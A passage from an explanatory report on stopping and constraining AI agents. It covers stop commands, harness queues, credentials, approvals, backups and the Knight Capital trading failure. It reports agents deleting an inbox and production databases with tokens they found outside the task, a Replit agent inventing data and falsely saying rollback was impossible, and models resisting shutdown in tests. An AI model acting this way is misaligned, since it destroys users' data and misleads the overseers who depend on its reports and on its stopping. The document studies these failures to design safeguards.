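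Some models have acted against shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. An agent that can run any command on its computer might also be able to change or restart the harness. The operator can reduce this risk by running the agent under a user account that cannot control the stop mechanism.

Revoking an agent's access works even when the harness has hung. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent workload its own identity so that an IT team can revoke its access. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, recommends credentials that expire. If the agent has its own identity, an operator away from the computer could cancel its login from a phone.

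Narrower permissions would have helped even more. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and an agent that could read her mail but not change it could have made them. Afterwards, the agent took the weaker precaution of adding a rule to its memory file about getting approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the contents of this file effectively survive compaction. But a model can still misread or ignore the rule, whereas the mail server would reject any deletion from a read-only account.

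### Which words counted as a stop

OpenClaw already had an abort command in February. The documentation told users to send "/stop" as a separate message. This aborted the current run, cleared the session's queued messages and stopped any helper runs the session had started. The reply gave the number of helper runs stopped.

Six words also worked without the slash: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The code, visible in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required an exact match. "Stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark. The developers had an automated test that checked that "stop please" did not abort a run.

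Version 2026.2.24, dated the day after Willison's post, recognized many more phrases, according to OpenClaw's release notes (2026). The table checks Yue's messages against the old and new lists.

| Time | Yue's message | Old list | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No abort | No abort |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No abort | Abort |
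| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No abort | Abort |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No abort | Abort |

If Yue's copy used the old list, the harness would have treated all four as ordinary messages. Her version isn't known, so the list alone doesn't establish why they failed. Three of the new phrases match her messages so closely that her case probably prompted the change, although the release notes don't mention her.

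Exact matching lets the bookkeeper write "Stop reminding Harding" without the harness aborting the reminders to everybody else. But a longer list still leaves gaps. In the February code, the comma in "Stop, don't do anything" made it an ordinary message, because the harness removed punctuation only from the end. The list also changes, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait".

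A stop button avoids the problem of wording, but the program behind it still has to respond. When a user clicks Slack's stop button, Slack sends an event to the agent's app, which then has to stop its work, clean up and confirm that it has stopped, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. If the developer hasn't set up the app to receive that event, Slack shows an unclickable loading indicator, which is better than a button that does nothing.

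Even a correctly worded stop command can fail because of who sends it, since OpenClaw drops commands from anyone outside a configured list of allowed senders, according to AllThings.How, a third-party guide. An operator can find such problems by starting a harmless run and trying to stop it from the phone they would use in an emergency.

### What a stop has to cover

A run usually has several operations in progress, and a stop that misses one of them can leave the agent working. The current model call is the easiest to overlook because it changes nothing outside the agent. Strands Agents, an agent framework, needed a fix so that cancelling a run also aborted its open requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Otherwise, the service may keep generating a reply that nobody will use, and may charge for it.

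Tools can stay active after the run that started them ends. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user stops a background command by asking the agent to kill it, so the stop depends on the model again. An operator at the computer can instead kill the command through the operating system. Closing OpenClaw may not be enough, because ending a program doesn't always end the programs it started.

Helper runs may need their own stop order. In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the current input or reply, while a separate shortcut kills all the helpers running in the background. The user must press the second shortcut twice within three seconds to confirm, according to Claude Code's documentation. A user who knows only Ctrl+C could leave those helpers running.

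A stop order must clear queued messages before it ends the active run, because OpenClaw starts the next message as soon as the session is free. Suppose the invoice agent is emailing customers in York while a second message, "Now do the Leeds customers", is waiting. If the bookkeeper orders a stop and the York run ends before the queue is cleared, the agent will start emailing the Leeds customers.

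| Step | If the harness aborts the active run first | If the harness cancels queued turns first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It aborts the York run | It cancels the Leeds message |
| 2 | The session is free, so the queue starts the Leeds run | It aborts the York run |
| 3 | It clears the queue, which is already empty | The queue has nothing to start |
| Result | Customers in Leeds get emails after the stop | No new run starts |

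OpenClaw now cancels queued turns first for this reason. It cancels only messages already waiting at the moment of the stop, so a message that arrives afterwards still runs once the old run has finished cleaning up. The bookkeeper can therefore follow "stop" with "Which customers did you email?" In a shared conversation, the stop cancels only work that the person sending it has authority over, so a colleague's queued message could still start a run.

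Messages can also arrive late. Soon after Yue's incident, OpenClaw added a cutoff to "/stop" so the harness could skip old messages in the backlog instead of acting on them after the stop.

In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, Ctrl+C stops everything, but Esc works in stages. If prompts are waiting, pressing Esc twice removes the latest one while the current operation continues. This is useful for a small correction, but in an emergency a user might see a prompt disappear and think the agent has stopped.

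Automatic restarts can undo a stop. Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code in which the command "claude stop" had no lasting effect if the software was restarting a background agent at the same moment. A retry timer or a scheduled job could also restart a stopped task, so the harness has to record that a person stopped the task and check that record before starting it again.

After an orderly restart, OpenClaw prompts a session that was running to resume, but it does not resume a run that somebody explicitly stopped. An operator who restarts OpenClaw to end a bad run may therefore cause it to resume. Closing the browser doesn't end the run either, because OpenClaw can continue after the user disconnects.

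A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between agents and the programs people use to control them, would make part of this a requirement. An agent that supports the new stop command would have to cancel all ongoing work in the session and free its resources. Support would be optional, though, so the operator would still have to check.

### What an abort leaves behind

Even a complete stop doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the bookkeeper aborts the invoice agent after the seventh of twelve reminders. If the agent hasn't saved those seven customers' names, a restart could email them again, just as it could after a run that hits its turn limit.

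The harness can avoid this by logging one line before it sends each email ("about to remind Harding") and another after the mail server accepts it. If the run is aborted, customers with both lines have been sent a reminder and customers with neither have not. If a customer has only the first line, the reminder may or may not have gone out, so somebody has to check the sent folder. At most one customer is in doubt if the emails go out one at a time, but all twelve could be if the agent requested them in parallel.

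By the time the operator reacts, stopping the agent may no longer stop all of its work. In the earlier example, the agent gave a mailing service five hundred reminders to send over an hour. The operator has to cancel that batch at the service, and after five minutes about 42 reminders will already have gone out.

OpenClaw's handling of users' answers is a good model for how a harness could treat doubtful cases such as an unconfirmed email or payment. When a user answers the agent's question and the confirmation gets lost, OpenClaw reports that the answer may or may not have been recorded. It doesn't resend the answer, and it advises the user to check the conversation before retrying.

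A hung run may still be active after OpenClaw aborts it, so a display should distinguish between "stop requested" and "stopped". Part of an aborted run's reply may also remain on the screen, and a sentence such as "I'm emailing all twelve customers now" doesn't show that any email went out.

### Checkpoints, repeats and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state that the operator can return to. In Copilot CLI, pressing Esc twice while the agent is idle lets the user roll the session back to an earlier point. Rollback helps most with things the harness controls, such as the conversation or files it has copied. Rolling back the invoice agent's session wouldn't recall its emails, and could make matters worse by removing the record that it sent them.

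For actions outside the harness, a way to undo them has to exist before the agent acts. An agent can move mail to the trash instead of deleting it permanently, or write reminders as drafts. The harness could also hold outgoing email for ten minutes so the bookkeeper has time to cancel a mistaken message. Undo also requires a record of what the agent changed. The trash folder may also hold messages the owner meant to delete, so restoring two hundred emails requires a list of the ones the agent moved.

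The unique keys described earlier can also prevent duplicates when a new run follows an abort, but only if the harness builds each key from the intended action, such as "second reminder for invoice 1043". If it builds the key from the run's number, the next run will produce a different key, and the mailing service will accept the duplicate. OpenClaw has a similar safeguard for incoming messages. Once a run has taken responsibility for a message, the agent doesn't repeat the work if the messaging app delivers that message again.

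### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that sorts one person's email is unlikely to count as high-risk. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the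 operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

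## Damage done in a few calls: coding agents that deleted databases

Yue had time to send four messages and run to her computer while her agent was still working. An operator has no time to intervene when one call does all the damage. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of two businesses, which held the live data behind their software, and both owners found out afterwards.

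### SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was building an app for its members with Replit. Replit's users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on the project, according to SaaStr. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

Replit's agent could write to that database while it worked on the app. There was only one database, although Lemkin had assumed that the preview version used separate data. He had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

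Lemkin had already complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false reports, including one about a unit test (an automatic check of a small piece of code), according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Then, during the freeze, some database queries came back empty and the agent ran destructive commands. "I panicked instead of thinking," it wrote afterwards, in a message that Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. SaaStr gives neither the number of calls nor the time they took, so "seconds" is only the agent's claim.

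The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, but told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's published instructions already said a rollback covers database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's claim deception, but notes that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the claim may have been a wrong guess. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

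### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion happened on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

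1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, without checking whether production used it too.
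5. Railway deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume. This took nine seconds.

Crane doesn't say how many calls the agent made before the last one. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The newest backup he could still reach was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

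When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but, like the reply Yue got, it's weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The deletion request is better documented, since Crane published it and Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), reproduces the same command.

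Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and the data may have come from those.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says Railway tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment and that Crane's had the widest access available, though he concedes that Railway's process made that kind the easiest to create. Each seems partly right. Apart from a login system for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and none would let a token edit web addresses without also letting it delete volumes.

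### Replaying the deletions

| Control | SaaStr | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Only if the run reached it before the deletion | Only if the run reached it while looking for a token |
| Concurrency guard | No sign of a second run to hold back | No sign of a second run to hold back |
| Loop detector | Only if the agent kept repeating the empty query | Only if the agent kept retrying the mismatched credential |
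| Live status display | Days earlier, by showing which database was in use | During the search for a token, if somebody was watching |

The steps at PocketOS could easily fit into ten turns. A turn limit low enough to prevent them would also stop most useful coding work, and even a one-turn limit allows one deletion.

Lemkin's freeze resembles a concurrency guard with the cap set to zero, because it allowed no run to change anything. If the database had enforced the freeze by refusing all writes, the destructive commands would have failed.

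A loop detector might have made things worse. If Crane's agent had tried the same credential three times, OpenClaw's current guard would have sent it a message advising a different approach, which is what the agent was trying when it deleted the volume.

The status display had the best chance of preventing the damage if it showed the problem well before the deletion. If each turn took five seconds, somebody watching Crane's agent might have had ten seconds to stop it between "found a token in an unrelated file" and the request to Railway. After that, stopping Cursor wouldn't have stopped the deletion. At SaaStr, a line reading "connected to: production database" could have corrected Lemkin's mistake on any of the previous days. The harness would have to get that information from the connection itself, because a display built on the agent's own reports would have repeated the false ones.

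### Why a limit on calls doesn't limit the harm

Suppose a run can make at most N calls and no single call can do more than a certain amount of harm, h. The total harm H then satisfies

$$H \le N \times h$$

Turn and time limits reduce N. This works well for the invoice agent if each unwanted reminder costs the firm about $2 in goodwill, because 50 calls can then do at most about $100 of harm. But if one permitted call can delete a database worth $200,000, cutting N from 50 to 1 leaves the possible loss at $200,000, and only lowering h can reduce it.

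A single call can also make many small deletions. In a later case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. If each turn took five seconds, the model could have made only about 20 calls in that time, averaging 2,400 deletions each. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. A command that seems to delete one small folder can therefore delete the contents of other folders too.

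### Runs that finish on time and report success

The same controls can fail to catch errors if the agent reports success. Suppose the mail server refuses five of the twelve reminders and the invoice agent writes "All twelve reminders sent". Like the misread date, this error triggers none of the limits, and the status display shows "completed", so the bookkeeper has no reason to look further.

An outside check like those described earlier would catch this. For the reminders, the harness can count the messages the mail server accepted. For code, it can run the tests itself and show the operator the output rather than the agent's description of it. The agent must not be able to edit those tests or the data they use, since invented data was one of Lemkin's complaints. Somebody has to write and maintain these checks, and some things have no obvious test, such as whether a reminder is polite enough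 for an old customer.

Claims about failure also need checking. An operator who wrongly believed a rollback was impossible might start rebuilding by hand or overwrite data that could still be recovered.

### Narrow credentials

An agent can't delete a database if its credentials don't permit it. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically after Lemkin's complaint, and its agent now works in development by default, according to SaaStr. With separate databases, an app that works in development may fail in production. When a user publishes an app, Replit updates the tables in the production database but doesn't copy some other parts, such as triggers, which are small programs that run when data changes.

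Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Such a mode depends on the harness to enforce it. Crane cites a December 2025 bug in Cursor's version, in which an agent kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A read-only login doesn't depend on the harness, and it would also have protected Yue's inbox.

Narrow credentials can also lead an agent to seek the broad access they are meant to prevent. Crane's agent lacked a working credential for its task, so it searched for one and found a more powerful one. The operator therefore has to keep broad tokens off any computer where the agent can read files. Railway offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on disk, expires quickly and covers only the projects the user selects. The agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, or find an old token and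 bypass the connection, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data.

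### Approval before irreversible actions

Some agents need the power to delete things. The harness or the outside service can then hold each deletion until a person approves it.

Railway is better placed than the harness to hold a destructive request for approval. Crane's agent sent its request with curl, a general program for talking to web services, and the dangerous part was the word "volumeDelete" inside the message. A harness that looks for well-known delete commands would probably let that through, and one that required approval for every use of curl would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Railway knows exactly what "volumeDelete" does, and its own agent already holds destructive operations for the user to review.

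Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name isn't enough if the agent can include it in the request, because the agent can probably look it up. A message to the owner's phone works better, provided the agent can't read the owner's messages.

The usual objection is that people stop reading approval prompts. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report claimed that many users simply set their agents to confirm everything. This isn't surprising if the agent asks at every turn. With 20 runs a day of 50 turns each, the operator gets 1,000 prompts. At ten seconds each, answering them takes nearly three hours, and if one in a thousand is dangerous, the operator approves about 999 harmless requests for each one that matters. (Usage data from coding agents, discussed later, give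 some measure of approval habits.)

The objection is a good argument against asking about every action, but a much weaker one against asking only about actions that nobody can undo, which might come up once a day or less. The wording also matters, because a tired person learns almost nothing from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" "Delete the PRODUCTION database and its backups?" would have shown Crane at once that something was wrong with a staging task. Some people will still approve such a request by mistake, so deletion shouldn't take effect immediately even after approval.

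An agent that needs permission at 2 am may have to wait until morning. The operator also has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Sending an email is one of them, so the invoice agent would again prompt the operator repeatedly. Approving the whole batch of twelve at once, with the names visible, would avoid that.

### Delayed deletion

When a user deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, the company kept it for 48 hours in case the user wanted it back. Deletion requests from programs, including the agent's, took effect at once. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with the delay he would have had almost the full two days to cancel the deletion. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

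A two-day delay can still be too short. If an agent deletes a database at 3 pm on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 3 pm on Sunday, before staff who are off for the weekend have noticed. The service should therefore notify the owner when the delay starts, and the agent's credential shouldn't let the agent shorten it.

Delaying permanent deletion doesn't prevent the outage, since the software loses its database as soon as the volume goes offline. It also doesn't protect against overwriting, because an agent that sets every customer's balance to zero hasn't deleted anything and so doesn't trigger the delay. The owner also pays for two more days of storage and needs another way to remove data that must disappear at once, such as a password saved by accident.

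### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup limits the loss to whatever changed since the last copy, provided the backup survives the accident. With daily backups outside the agent's reach, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings rather than three months' worth. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, but Crane evidently hadn't accounted for that. After his post, sungkhum asked Railway about the problem in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another customer replied that they had added their own separate backup.

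The safest backup is a copy in a different account, made with a credential that can add backups but not change or delete them. The agent should have no access to that account. Somebody also has to test restoring from the backup occasionally, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Backups cost money, and Replit charges for a production database's stored history according to how much the data changes and how long the user keeps the history. Restoring a backup replaces the current data, which only Replit's support staff can then recover, so Replit asks the user to type "restore" first. A rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including good work, so an agent shouldn't be able to start one by itself.

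### What METR's collection can show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

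Neither database deletion seems to be on the list, since its public cases come from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI. The PocketOS deletion would presumably rate for overreach, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or use that token, but hardly for deception, because the agent admitted what it had done. The SaaStr deletion might rate for both, depending on whether the false reports were deliberate. METR's scales depend largely on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent and don't measure damage, so deleting a company's data with a token from an open file might rate quite low.

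METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases. But when a deletion takes nine seconds, monitoring may only help operators learn sooner what they need to restore.

The list can't show how often agents do such things, because METR has no count of the runs. Forty-four incidents would be alarming in ten thousand runs but very few in a billion. The incidents also aren't a fair sample. METR picked 18 because they were interesting, from more than 100 cases of cheating it had found in its own tests. Another 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. A company that publishes less contributes fewer incidents, however its agents behave. Only two cases came privately from companies.

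Collections based on news reports have a different bias. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page includes the Replit deletion, which became news after a well-known founder posted screenshots. The same loss at a little-known firm might never reach the press. Some details are also wrong. The machine-written entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data.

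An operator can count runs of their own agent, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. If every run has the same small chance p of deleting something important, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit for p:

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without a deletion, the true chance of a deletion per run could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At 20 runs a day, that would mean one about every 17 days.

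## Warnings nobody acted on: Knight Capital's trading program in 2012

At PocketOS, nobody had time to step in once the agent had sent its request, but Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had more time and more warning. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, even though senior staff could see the positions building up. An internal system had been sending emails about the underlying fault since 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened.

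Knight's trading program was ordinary software with no language model, but it is a useful case because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, examined Knight's controls one by one. Most of the evidence about Yue's inbox and the two deleted databases, by contrast, comes from the people involved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it traces the fault to the position of a single counter in the code.

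### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight's router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. If a customer wanted 500 shares, for example, the router might send five child orders for 100 shares each. A counter added up the shares bought, and the router stopped at 500. The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
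2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.
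4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag set to "yes" arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping.

The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. It had also sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

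Knight Capital Group (2012) reported pre-tax losses of $461.1 million from the incident. The firm nearly went bankrupt and survived because a group of investors quickly put in $400 million, according to Gandel's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012).

The SEC thinks a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the incident. A short script that compared hashes of the code on the eight servers would also have found the one that differed. Once the fault was live, Knight depended on other controls, each of which has an equivalent in an agent.

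| What went wrong at Knight | Equivalent control for an agent |
|---|---|
| The counter no longer ended the child orders | A stopping condition that covers the loop |
| Nothing linked the growing positions to a limit on the firm's capital | A budget that the harness enforces |
| Nobody acted on 97 emails | Status designed as an alert |
| Staff had no procedure for halting the router | An abort, and a rule about when to use it |

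### Checking what comes out

The counter was supposed to stop the loop, but after 2005 it no longer covered the code that Power Peg repeated, much like the misplaced limits in published agent code. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Knight had several checks for erroneous orders, but they ran before the router and examined the 212 customer orders, which were fine. The SEC found no adequate check at the point where orders left the router, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. The same mistake in an agent would be to screen the user's request but not the resulting tool calls.

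Unlike a turn limit, a comparison like this doesn't require anyone to guess the right number. An order for 500 shares should never lead to the purchase of 501. Some agent tasks have a natural maximum too. If the accounting system lists twelve overdue invoices, the harness can refuse to send a thirteenth reminder.

Limits on individual orders would have done much less. Knight had a price limit that kept each order within 9.5 per cent of the best price on the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The trades were also small, averaging about 100 shares and a loss of about $115 each. In the earlier bound on harm, H ≤ N × h, Knight's router had a small h but an N of 4 million, whereas the agent at PocketOS made a single call with an enormous h.

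### Ninety-seven emails

Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate set of orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered the emails by running into the same installation fault. Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards.

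Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Unlike an ordinary message, which only records an event, an alert has to reach a particular person who knows they are expected to act and has some idea of what to do. If that person doesn't respond, the alert should go to someone else or trigger an automatic stop.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring. This seems right, though just reading them might not have been enough. Knight hadn't used Power Peg for nine years, so some recipients may never have heard of it, and "disabled" sounds reassuring. A warning such as "One server is running code we retired in 2003. Don't send it any orders" would have been much harder to ignore, but to produce it Knight would have needed a check that compared the servers.

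Turning every message into an alert wouldn't work either, because people would stop reading the alerts, as they do with constant approval prompts. The SEC doesn't report how many automatic emails these staff received on a normal day, so it's hard to judge how much the 97 stood out. One option is to reserve alerts for errors that need a decision and for unusual patterns, such as a new error that recurs every minute. For the invoice agent, "reminder sent" belongs in a log, while "the mail server has rejected the agent's login" should go to the bookkeeper's phone, and the harness should hold the run until somebody answers.

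### A limit with no connection to the router

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions appear in the "33 Account". The account mixed trades from several sources, including ones held there temporarily because Knight's systems couldn't match them to a customer's order, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the positions were coming from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or give automatic warnings. It also fell behind during heavy trading, which made some of its reports inaccurate.

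The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, counting purchases and short sales together. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. A person couldn't have reacted that quickly, but software could have if Knight had connected the limit to the router. Knight already used this kind of automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

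What a limit counts also matters. A limit on the difference between purchases and short sales would have counted only about $350 million, because the two largely cancelled out. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out orders still waiting to trade, so a group could have exceeded its limit before the excess appeared in the figures.

An agent's budget can have the same gap. Suppose an agent has spent $9 of a $10 budget and starts five helper runs at once that will each cost $1. If the harness checks only the money already spent, it allows all five and the total comes to $14. To prevent this, it has to set aside each helper's dollar before the helper starts.

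### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The team undid only half of the latest change, which was involved in the fault. They removed the new code, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which switched on Power Peg in the old code. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible repair, but here it exposed eight times as many orders to the fault, if each server received an equal share. The SEC doesn't report when the team did this or how many of the trades resulted from it.

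An operator could make a similar mistake with an agent. Suppose an update makes the invoice agent record its reminders in a new file, and one customer then gets the same reminder twice. The bookkeeper reinstalls the old version. It checks only the old file, which has no record of the recent reminders, so it emails everybody again.

A team that has to act without a diagnosis can at least try the repair in one place first. If Knight's team had removed the new code from only one server, that server would have failed too, but the other six would have kept working and the team would have learned that the repair was wrong.

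It would have been better to disconnect the router before trying to repair it, because disconnecting it required no diagnosis. The router handled about 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares, and customers' orders would have had to wait or go through another system. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute that the fault continued.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. That decision is easier to make in advance than during an emergency. For example, the firm could have let anyone on the team disconnect the router once an account passed ten times its limit. The SEC doesn't explain how Knight finally stopped the orders. In a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight said it had since removed the software.

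### What the market access rule required

Knight was already under a legal duty to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, and most of it applied from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives an example of what a delay can cost. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes:

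$$1{,}000 \times 120 \times 300 \times \$20 = \$720\text{ million}$$

The rule therefore requires automatic checks that reject orders before they leave the broker if they would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker has to count orders when it sends them rather than when they trade, although it may discount those that are unlikely to trade. The SEC also suggested early warnings when orders approach a threshold, but only in addition to the automatic block.

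A broker may divide a customer's limit among several exchanges. With $1 million of credit and five exchanges, it can allow $200,000 at each, but it can't then move unused credit from one exchange to another. Giving each helper run a fixed share of the budget likewise keeps the total within it, even if the helpers can't see one another's spending, though some of the money may go unused.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's annual certificate was also defective. Because of a drafting error, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

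Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, its enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

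FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that some firms still set unreasonable limits or exempt certain types of order from their checks. It counts "hard" blocks, which stop an order from going out, among the practices it considers effective. A "soft" block leaves the decision to a member of staff, who should follow written steps and record the reason for releasing the order. FINRA also wants firms to test whether their hard blocks work, and to return temporarily raised limits to their old values. An operator who raises an agent's turn limit for one long job could easily forget to lower it again.

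### How far an agent resembles Knight's router

An agent can fail as Knight's router did, by repeating an action that changes things outside the program. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after it stopped the router.

An AI agent is only partly comparable to Knight's router in speed. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent that takes five seconds a turn would complete 540 turns in 45 minutes. However, a single call by the agent could start a much faster process, as in the alleged deletion of 48,000 files.

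The comparison is weaker for blocking the program. Power Peg could only keep sending orders, so an automatic block at the router's exit would have contained it. An agent can respond to a block by trying something else, as Crane's did when its credential failed. FINRA describes AI agents as acting "without predefined rules or logic programming" and warns that they may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. That description is slightly overstated because the harness consists of predefined rules, but those rules don't determine the model's next action. A block on an agent therefore has to cover other routes to the same result.

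This flexibility can also help, because a model that reads "order already complete" may well stop buying, whereas the router could not use that information.

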